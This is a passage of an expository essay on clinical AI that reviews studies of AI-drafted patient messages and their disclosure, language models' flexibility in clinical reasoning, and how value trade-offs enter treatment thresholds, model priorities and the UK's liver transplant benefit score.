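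A larger field study from New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), followed 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Turnaround was 6.76% shorter when they used a draft, or about 20 seconds per response according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The study was observational, so part of the difference may come from staff choosing drafts for messages that were easy to answer anyway. The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review.

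The New York physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A physician who trims a draft to its facts may make it seem less empathetic to the patient.

Better drafts might not save much more time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the text on average, but the paper did not report a significant time saving. It calls this an "accountability paradox", because a physician who is responsible for a report has to check all of it, however accurate it is. Portal messages are shorter, but checking them similarly takes up much of the time a good draft could save. The relief clinicians describe may still be real, since many people find it easier to correct a draft than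 to write one.

### Whether to tell the patient

Marcus will probably assume that his urologist wrote the reply. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how patients react when they learn that AI wrote a reply. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System rated replies to hypothetical messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians had written some of the replies and GPT-3.5 had written the others. Regardless of who had written a reply, the researchers added a note attributing it to a human, a note attributing it to AI, or no note.

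On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for the AI's text than for the physicians', and the feeling of being cared for was 0.43 points higher. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. This penalty resembles the label effect in the empathy experiments but is small. With the AI label, 78% of ratings were favourable, compared with 82% with the human label. The researchers found no sign that the label mattered more for serious topics. Unlabelled replies did about as well as those with a human label, which may mean that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise.

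Cavalier and colleagues conclude that health systems should disclose the use of AI. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of advice, and that concealment would widen the existing gap in knowledge and power between clinicians and patients. They do not consider the small loss of satisfaction a good reason to withhold this information.

The case against disclosure is that clinicians make the words their own by approving them. Doctors have long signed letters drafted by colleagues or based on a template, and patients hold the signatory responsible. If Marcus's urologist has read the draft, corrected it and decided that it matches what she means, a label could make him wrongly think that a machine is advising him. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, adds that a bare notice will mean little to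 patients and a full explanation may overwhelm them.

This argument is fairly strong for a sentence like "your iron levels look normal", because the patient mainly needs it to be true and needs someone to be accountable for it. It is weaker for "I'm sorry you're going through this", which tells the patient something about the doctor. If the doctor approved that sentence without thinking about the patient, it misleads him even though the medical advice is correct. The argument also assumes that clinicians read drafts before approving them, but some physicians approved Biro's faulty drafts and sent them unchanged.

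Not telling patients about AI drafting may also harm clinicians who write their own replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* summarises a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals correctly identified replies by real doctors only half the time. Once patients know that AI drafting is common, they may well suspect that AI drafted a message their clinician wrote. On balance, the case for telling patients is stronger, particularly as the measured downside is so small.

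The wording of the disclosure is harder to settle. Of five statements, Cavalier's participants most often ranked first "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", and Duke is adopting it. The statement fairly describes a draft the doctor has reworked, but it is misleading if she sent the draft unchanged. Participants only ranked the statements, so the effect of this one on satisfaction is unknown. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, sharing the credit with a physician did not remove the label penalty.

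### Writing first and getting suggestions afterwards

AI can also help with wording after a person has written a reply. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer-support platform. All received basic training in empathy and then answered ten posts each. The researchers randomly assigned some to write alone and others to write with HAILEY, a system they could ask for suggestions. If a supporter answered a post about stress at work with "Don't worry!", HAILEY might propose replacing it with "It must be a real struggle!" The supporter could accept the suggestion, reword it or ignore it.

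Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with HAILEY 46.9% of the time and those written without it 37.4% of the time, and rated the two equal the rest of the time. An automated measure of empathy rose from 1.48 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 6, with a larger gain among supporters who said they found the task difficult. The trial predates today's chatbots and excluded posts about suicide and self-harm. It measured the empathy expressed in replies but did not ask the original posters whether they felt supported.

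HAILEY's order of work is the part that is useful for clinicians. The supporter had to read the post and decide what to say before seeing any suggestion, so the model could not influence that first judgement. The model then helped with sympathetic wording, which the Dartmouth models also did well. But a clinician would still have to write the reply, so this design would probably save her little time.

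### The edits that matter

Most edits Marcus's urologist could make to a draft, such as shortening it or replacing a stiff phrase, would hardly affect him. The edits that affect a patient's care mostly add something the model left out, such as a question or a warning to seek urgent help, or remove a premature diagnosis or plan. Others adapt the reply to the patient and the clinic. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery and found that one of the main kinds of edit was adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. When the doctors told the model what to change instead of editing the answers themselves, they saved effort but introduced errors. A clinician should therefore probably type the important corrections herself.

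An interface could make these edits more likely. It could show the patient's message and ask the clinician how urgent it is before showing the draft, which might have helped with the blood clot and the sick child in Biro's simulation. It could also leave the diagnosis blank for the clinician to fill in. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest replacing some drafted content with "nudges" towards a theme where clinicians differ in what they would write. For example, a nudge might point out that the reply to a patient in pain lacks a question about when the pain began. These proposals need testing with clinicians who have full inboxes.

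Every prompt adds a step to a process that health systems adopted to save time, and clinicians who see the same prompt 500 times a week will learn to click past it. It would make sense to reserve prompts for messages that mention a new symptom or could affect a decision. A note confirming an appointment can go out after a glance, but the reply to Marcus should wait until his urologist has considered how his sleepless nights affect the choice between treatment and monitoring.

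## Adapting to the patient who does not fit the pattern

Marcus's message about his sleepless nights will help him only if his urologist is willing to change her plan because of it. Doctors often have to change their plans, because a new fact can cast doubt on a diagnosis or make the standard treatment a bad idea. Researchers disagree about how well language models can do the same.

### How clinicians change their minds

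Illness scripts help an experienced doctor reach a likely diagnosis quickly. When a patient with known epilepsy collapses, for example, the script for a seizure fits before anyone has examined him. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026) uses this patient to illustrate anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information and discount what comes later. His electrocardiogram (ECG) shows complete heart block, in which the signals that make the heart's main pumping chambers beat don't reach them. A seizure does not explain that finding well. A doctor who notices this will suspect that his heart slowed until his brain ran short of blood, in which case he may need a pacemaker.

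Doctors guard against anchoring by keeping a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, and revising it as results arrive. Probability theory gives a rule for how far each result should shift their belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the finding is under one diagnosis divided by how common it is under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds before the ECG were 9 to 1 in favour of a seizure, and that heart block is 100 times as common after a collapse caused by the heart as after a seizure. The odds become 9 to 100, so the chance of a seizure falls from 90% to about 8%. Few doctors do this calculation at the bedside, but a good one will change her mind by roughly the right amount. A finding equally common under both diagnoses has a ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate.

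Choosing a treatment depends even more on the particular patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a preprint by Goh and colleagues, gives the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient. An immediate biopsy may be best if he is unlikely to come back, while one scheduled for later may be better if the health system can make sure he does. If he is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, a scan may be better. A doctor has to know about the patient and the local clinic to choose between these plans for the same nodule.

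Doctors also depart from guidelines, which often rest on trials whose participants had fewer illnesses than many patients do. Suppose a guideline based on the ProtecT trial recommended surgery or radiation for every man with a tumour like Tomás's, to make the cancer less likely to spread. The side effects of surgery begin soon afterwards, while the benefit builds up over many years. That might be a reasonable trade-off for the men in the trial, but Tomás might well die of heart failure before he could benefit. His doctor can give this reason for ignoring the guideline, and a colleague can check it more easily than a hunch.

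### Questions with a misleading familiar answer

Language models learn from text in which familiar cues usually lead to familiar conclusions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, written to test whether models can avoid such a conclusion when it is wrong. The questions exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a person sticks with a familiar method even though the problem calls for another.

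In one question, a patient taking a blood thinner has become less alert. In an ordinary exam, this would suggest a brain bleed and call for a head scan. But this patient has anencephaly and, as the question describes it, no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. The correct answer is to gather more information. GPT-4o instead argued that the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording made a bleed possible. Another question involved an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, and o1 proposed measuring it on the forehead with a cuff that doesn't exist.

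Five physicians averaged 66% on the test, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. The models were also overconfident in that they often gave the same wrong answer when the researchers repeated a question 15 times with trivial changes to the patient's age. Few doctors will meet a patient like the one without a brain, but the questions required only basic medical knowledge, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the models' mistakes.

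Newer models do much better. Several of the same researchers repeated the test in January 2026, and *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude answered 11 correctly and 5 incorrectly with high consistency, compared with 9 and 8 for DeepSeek-R1 in the earlier study.

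The comparison still relies on five physicians, whose true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. Kim and colleagues also published the questions, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Even so, the second study makes it hard to keep citing the first as evidence of what current models can't do.

In *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical tests for language models, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found a different sort of fragility on the same questions. When they shuffled the answer options, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with 2 when the order stayed the same. The variation rose only from 3 points to 5 for GPT-5.1 and from 2 to 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An average score can hide this variation, which matters in practice because a patient's treatment should not depend on which option comes first.

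Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct answers to questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, with "None of the other answers". In one question, the correct answer had been "Reassurance". With that option gone, a model had to reject all the remaining treatments instead of recognising the usual answer. A clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct for 68 of the altered questions.

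All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Rejecting every option is harder than picking the best one, and people would probably lose marks too. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model which really reasoned through the questions would have scored the same both times, because the medicine had not changed. They tested no doctors on the altered questions, so the study cannot show how much of the fall is peculiar to machines. The large differences between models are more informative, and the two that lost least were those trained to reason at length before answering. The experiments date from March and April 2025, so they don't cover any model in use in late 2026.

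### Revising a judgement by the right amount

Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, come closer to ordinary practice. *ER-Reason* (2025) explains that each item gives a clinical scenario, a hypothesis and a new piece of evidence, then asks how the evidence should change a clinician's belief in the hypothesis. An item might describe a woman with sudden chest pain, suggest a blood clot in the lung, and then add that she took a long flight yesterday. The test-taker answers on a five-point scale from −2 (the clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 meaning no change.

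There is no single correct answer. A panel of experts takes the test first, and in the usual scoring method an answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

credit = experts who chose this answer ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer

If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. So a test-taker who sees that the flight matters but overestimates its importance gets half the credit.

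McCoy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 such items and compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, GPT-4o scored 63.9%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The models chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognise when new information should change nothing.

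Models trained to reason at length did better on mARC-QA, but the pattern is less clear on this test. The best model was trained this way, though GPT-4o, which was not, outscored several that were. This is probably because the two tests require different skills. In the mARC-QA question about the blood thinner, one fact settles the answer, and a model that works through the logic will find it. The long flight is only one consideration, and the test-taker has to judge how much it counts.

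This scoring rewards agreement with experts, and nobody checked the answers against real patients' outcomes. Experts can be wrong, so a model might disagree with the panel for a good reason. However, irrelevant information seems a poor reason to change a diagnosis, so the overconfidence is probably a real fault. The models McCoy tested date from 2025 or earlier, and improvement on mARC-QA does not show that newer models have also overcome this fault.

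A more recent study by Rao and colleagues (2026) also found weakness in the early stages of a case. The researchers gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students marked the output at each stage against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Medical Economics reports that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The failures on the differential could matter in practice, because doctors choose tests while the diagnosis is still open and may never test for a condition missing from the differential. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models scored between 64% and 78% on the study's combined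 measure of reasoning, with newer ones generally doing better.

### Whether the weakness is permanent

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) argues that such failures are built into language models. In its tests of four kinds of clinical inference, models repeatedly failed even when they had the relevant knowledge. The paper attributes this to models lacking structured internal representations of the possibilities, and concludes that making them larger will not be enough.

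The improvement on mARC-QA counts against the strong form of this view. Within about a year, the best score rose from below the physicians' average to above it, and the newer systems are still language models. Developers achieved this by training models to reason in steps, which is a change of method as well as of size, and mARC-QA covers only one kind of inflexibility. A defender of the view could still claim that some kinds of clinical reasoning remain difficult for present models, but this much weaker claim gives no reason to expect the difficulty to last.

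### Cases where models did well

The tests described so far were designed to expose weaknesses. Goh and colleagues (2025) instead ran a randomised trial of ordinary management reasoning, in which 92 physicians worked through five written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, and so better than those who did not.

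Goh and colleagues found this surprising, because management depends so much on a patient's circumstances. One explanation is that each written case already contained the relevant circumstances. If the text says that the man with the lung nodule has missed his last three appointments, a model can easily infer that he should have his biopsy before he leaves hospital. In a real hospital, someone would first have to find out about the missed appointments and realise that they mattered.

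The same caution applies to the o1 study by Brodeur and colleagues, which is otherwise the best evidence that models can handle unusual patients. Besides the emergency department cases, the study tested o1 on 143 diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These cases deliberately feature patients who do not fit an obvious pattern, and epocrates reports that the model consistently outperformed physicians across the study's diagnostic tasks. A system that could only repeat the most familiar answer would do badly on such cases, so the result is evidence against a general inability to reason flexibly.

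This result seems to conflict with Rao's finding about differential diagnoses because the two studies measured different things. For the published puzzles, the researchers checked whether the model's list included the correct diagnosis, whereas Rao and colleagues judged whether the whole list was appropriate. A list can include the right disease but omit others that a doctor should rule out, or contain so many that it is little help.

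The scoring of o1's test plans may also have been generous. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by a physician who blogs as allenlimd, describes the case of a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The model proposed referrals to four specialists and more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. A real patient would have to undergo those tests, yet the plan received 1 out of 2, the mark for "helpful". This is one blogger's reading of one case, and it does not affect the diagnostic results, but it shows how marking can reward a long list when adapting to a patient often means leaving out tests and referrals.

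Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that making diagnoses and plans from written information is only a small part of what most doctors do. In the emergency cases, doctors and nurses had already spoken to the patients, examined them and decided what to write down. The study therefore shows that o1 could reason well from other people's observations, but does not show whether it could have made those observations itself.

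### When patients have to describe the problem themselves

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, tested what happens when no clinician writes up the case. 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in medical scenarios, said what might be wrong and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

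When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the transcripts, information was lost in both directions. Many participants left out details that the models needed, much as a patient might tell a doctor that her stomach hurts but not when the pain began, and the models often answered without asking for them. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In most conversations the models named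 a relevant condition, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

A perfect conversation would have prevented most of the errors in identifying conditions, but only a small part of the errors in choosing an action. With the full scenario, the models missed only about 5% of the conditions, so nearly all of the drop to 34.5% came from the conversation. But they chose the wrong action about 44% of the time even with the full scenario, and the conversation added at least 12 percentage points to that error rate.

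The participants were healthy people acting out a script. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models were also old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, so a developer who claims a newer model has solved the problem should test it with real people too.

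### What better models could fix

When an AI system gives bad advice about an unusual patient, adding the missing fact and asking again can show whether the model or its information was at fault. Suppose a model diagnosed a seizure without an ECG result. If it still diagnoses a seizure when given the result, it has reasoned badly. If it now suggests a heart problem, the problem was that nobody had done an ECG or passed on the result.

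By this test, the models were at fault for the failures on mARC-QA and the script concordance items, because the questions contained everything needed to answer them. Newer models already avoid many of the mARC-QA failures. The script concordance failure, giving new evidence too much weight, may also diminish, though this needs testing on current models. Better models could also prevent some of the problems in the Oxford study by asking when the pain began before they offer advice. The AI drafts of portal messages also didn't ask such questions first.

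However well a model reasons, it will lack some facts. A chatbot cannot feel whether an abdomen is rigid, and a patient may not know that this matters. The chatbot won't have the information that the local clinic has a three-month wait for biopsies unless someone has provided it. Chida's patient did not mention her sister's cancer until a doctor noticed where she was looking. People other than doctors can also supply such facts. A nurse can examine the abdomen, and a daughter can report that her father has stopped taking his pills. Devices can supply some too, as the sensor in an insulin pump does.

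A hospital needs different remedies for the two kinds of failure. Replacing the model may help the man whose ECG it misread. It won't help the man with the lung nodule if his record shows three missed appointments but not that he has no way to get to the clinic. Someone has to ask him why he missed them and record the answer where whoever plans his biopsy will see it.

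## Value trade-offs in treatment and allocation

A model could have every relevant fact about a patient and still give him bad advice, because facts alone don't determine how much one outcome should count against another. Most treatment decisions weigh benefits and harms to the same patient, while allocation decisions, such as who gets a donated liver, benefit one person at the expense of another. In both cases, people can easily mistake a value trade-off for a technical detail.

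### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding whether to treat someone who may or may not benefit. It assumes two options and two possible states of the patient, which makes four outcomes. Each outcome gets a number, called a utility, for how good it would be for the patient. *The threshold model revisited* labels the utilities like this:

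| | Patient needs the treatment | Patient does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

If p is the probability that the patient needs the treatment, the expected utility of each option is:

treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

The benefit of needed treatment, B, is U1 − U3. The harm of needless treatment, H, is U4 − U2. Treating is therefore better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

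p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of benefit above which treating is better than not treating, given how the patient weighs benefit against harm.

Suppose surgery has a 15% chance of sparing a man with early prostate cancer a dangerous spread of the disease. (The numbers are illustrative.) If he thinks that benefit matters nine times as much as the harm of a needless operation, surgery is worthwhile for him when the chance of benefit is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so he should have it. Another man with the same tumour and the same odds thinks the benefit matters three times as much as the harm. His threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, so he should wait. Neither man is making a mistake, because their choices differ only in how they weigh the benefit against the harm.

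A system that recommended surgery whenever p exceeded 0.20 would advise both men to wait. Its developers would have assumed, perhaps without realising it, that everyone values the benefit at four times the harm. The advice to wait would be wrong for the first man even if the estimate of 0.15 were exactly right. A more accurate estimate could settle the matter only if it were below 0.10 or above 0.25, where the two men would agree.

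The formula can also represent Marcus's dread of waiting. Suppose he starts with the second man's values, a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, and living with an untreated cancer makes waiting worse by 0.5 whether or not the cancer ever spreads. The benefit of needed treatment rises to 3.5, the harm of needless treatment falls to 0.5, and his threshold drops from 0.25 to 0.125. At a probability of 0.15, he should now choose treatment. If the model left out worry, his threshold would stay at 0.25 and the recommendation would be to wait.

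Real decisions are often more complicated. For example, Marcus could start with monitoring and have surgery later. Few people could say offhand whether a benefit is worth three or nine times a harm, but anyone who recommends treatment at a given probability has implicitly accepted some such ratio. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* describes the costs of each outcome as an additional input that the user has to provide.

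### How values get into a model

Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that people make value judgements at every stage of building and using a medical model. One of their examples is a simple equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black, which brought the estimate closer to measured kidney function. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race. The dispute was partly about how to weigh accuracy against other goals, and measuring kidney function could not settle that question.

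Choosing which outcome a tool predicts is another value judgement. Judging by the ProtecT trial, a prostate cancer tool that predicted deaths from the disease would show little difference between surgery and monitoring. One that predicted spread would favour surgery, and one that predicted urinary leakage would favour monitoring. The time horizon also matters. Surgery looks worse over five years than over fifteen because its side effects come before its benefits.

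A model can learn the values of earlier decision-makers from its training data. A model trained to recommend whatever doctors did for similar patients would learn how those doctors and patients weighed the risk of cancer against the risk of incontinence, along with any medical knowledge in their choices. Developers of language models also have people rank the model's answers, then train it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If such raters tend to prefer cautious answers, the model will probably be cautious with patients who would rather take a risk.

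The person who writes the prompt also influences what the model says. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was fairly short but had no clear hormone deficiency. As his doctor, GPT-4 wrote to the insurer that his bone age of 15 left a "narrowing window of opportunity" for growth hormone. As the insurer, it cited the same bone age as a sign of normal growth and refused to pay. The doctor prompt had told GPT-4 to seek approval, so the letters are better evidence that it can argue for either side than that its own recommendation would change. Still, a patient who read only one letter would not know that GPT-4 could have written the other just as easily.

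Yu and colleagues recommend borrowing from decision analysis, which estimates probabilities and utilities separately. They also conclude that AI makes a thoughtful physician's guidance on values more essential than ever. Their examples support the recommendation better than the conclusion, because they show that someone has to find out what the patient cares about, but a nurse or a well-designed questionnaire might do that too.

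### Which way language models lean

Developers don't write treatment thresholds into general-purpose language models, so researchers have to infer the models' values from their choices. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and gave them to 12 models and 25 US physicians. In one, a doctor must either discharge a psychiatric patient or hold them in hospital against their will.

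The researchers sorted the considerations under four principles that are common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). They labelled each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each principle, scored as +1, −1 or 0. The involuntary hold, for example, promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. They then looked for the weights (w) that best explained each model's choices:

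log-odds of choosing option 1 = wA × ΔA + wB × ΔB + wN × ΔN + wJ × ΔJ

Each Δ is option 1's score on a principle minus option 2's, so it runs from −2 to +2. A model that consistently chooses the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when that option scores worse on other principles, will get a large wA. The researchers then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. These four models were further from the group's profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The other eight models were within that range, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were the closest to the group. So most of the models had priorities that a patient might also find in a doctor, though perhaps one with strong views.

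The models were also very consistent. Chandak and colleagues asked each of them every question ten times, and in 82% of the cases a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. But each physician answered only once, and might well have been as consistent as a model if asked ten times, so the results don't show that models are unusually rigid. The concern is that a hospital using one model for everyone would apply the same priorities to all its patients, whereas patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities. The models' explanations would not necessarily alert anyone to this, because they usually mentioned considerations on both sides before recommending an option.

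The exact weights are less reliable than the comparison with physicians. When other physicians relabelled the options, the ranking of models by distance from the physician group changed little, but only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mostly through academic medical centres, and the study did not measure how patients would weigh the principles. The results apply only to the model versions tested, several of which already have successors.

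*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports a different pattern, in which all 11 models favoured justice most often. This usually meant distributing resources equally, and less often giving more to those in greater need. When autonomy and beneficence conflicted directly, the models consistently preferred autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the low weight that four of Chandak's models gave it. The two studies used different cases and methods, and dilemmas about rare diseases may draw attention to how a health system divides its money. A hospital should therefore be wary of choosing a model for its "values" on one test, and would learn more by testing the model on the decisions it will support.

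In three models that Chandak and colleagues tested further, rewording the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9% of choices, compared with 3% when the text was unchanged. Reversing what those sentences implied changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to more than the wording, but about three-quarters of their choices stayed the same after the reversal. There may have been other good reasons for some of those choices. According to the same study, it is still unclear whether a user can reliably steer a model towards a particular patient's priorities, and the evidence so far suggests that steering has limited effect.

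One way to test whether a patient's wishes affect a model's advice is to give the model the same case with and without a statement of those wishes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) does this with 13 statements and measures how far the advice moves, as a fraction of the largest possible shift. The measure ignores direction, so if a patient asked for less aggressive care, a model that recommended more would score the same as one that recommended less by the same amount. The study also used only two cases and ran each condition once. A hospital that adopted the method would need many more cases and a separate check on the direction of the shift.

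### The UK's liver transplant score

Equal distribution is not much help with a donated liver, which usually goes to one person. The UK once offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to estimated need. In 2013 a working group began to compare alternatives for NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation. A system based on need would favour the patient likely to die soonest without a transplant. One based on utility would favour the patient likely to live longest with it. One based on benefit would use the difference between the two:

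transplant benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The working group had to recommend the liver allocation system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations, a benefit-based system reduced deaths and maximised life-years across the population. The UK introduced this system in March 2018. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, its Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. A patient's score therefore changes with each liver. The British Liver Trust says the liver is offered to the person with the highest score on the national list, if that person's doctors think it suitable. The doctors can turn down a liver, but the score determines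 the ranking.

The UK's scheme for offering donor livers by transplant benefit met its own aims. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the first two years deaths on the waiting list fell, survival after joining the list improved, and survival after transplantation did not suffer. But the scheme also redirected livers from younger patients to older ones. agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. A longer wait may be reasonable for someone who is less ill. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues raise a more serious concern in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, arguing that some younger patients seemingly could not get a transplant however ill they became.

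Part of the explanation is that the score counts survival only over the next five years. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) says that the five-year limit was used because longer follow-up data were lacking, and that it underestimates the benefit to younger people. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in young adults.

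A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old would each live one more year without a liver transplant, while with one the younger patient would live another 30 years and the older another 12. The lifetime benefit is 29 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older, but over five years it is four years for each. If the younger patient could instead live two years without a transplant, her lifetime benefit would still be 28 years, but her five-year benefit would fall to three, and the liver would go to the older patient. The five-year cap removes the decades that would have put younger patients ahead, so the order depends on small differences in how long patients can survive without a transplant.

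There is a reasonable case for leaving those decades out, because predictions 30 years ahead are unreliable and a score that counted every year would put nearly all younger patients ahead of nearly all older ones. A ranking based purely on need would ignore the extra decades too. Death rates also became more equal across age groups under the new scheme, which older patients could fairly call an improvement. The weakness in the UK's approach is how the horizon was chosen. If PSC Support is right that it followed from the available data, then a limit on the records decided how much a young person's later life should count, and the public might have wanted to discuss that.

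The score has changed since 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind it in October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. By then, a letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, had drawn attention to implausible results and called for transparency.

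A formal review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a September 2025 draft, lists many of its recommendations. These include no longer using age as an unadjusted variable, basing the score on need while accounting for quality of life, simplifying the design, giving patients a tool to calculate their scores, and creating an appeals process. That December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, would help lead its implementation. The scheme was to be replaced in future, so patients waiting then were still subject to the old score.

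These recommendations would change the ethical values behind the score as well as its technical quality. Moving from benefit towards need would mean giving some livers to people who will gain fewer years from them. Including quality of life could let a patient who is exhausted and in pain move ahead of one who is closer to death. PSC Support welcomes the inclusion of quality of life but accepts that doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in this context. An appeals process might help sooner, since a patient could point out something important that the formula leaves out.

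### Letting the patient's values change the advice

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) argued that medicine risks returning to paternalism if the value judgements in AI treatment advice are fixed and covert, with a computer replacing the doctor who knows best. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments to cancer doctors. She called for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals and helps clinicians discuss them.

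Pauker and Kassirer's formula suggests what this could look like. A prostate cancer tool does not need a threshold of its own. Given p, it can work out the ratio of benefit to harm at which treatment becomes worthwhile:

B ÷ H = (1 − p) ÷ p

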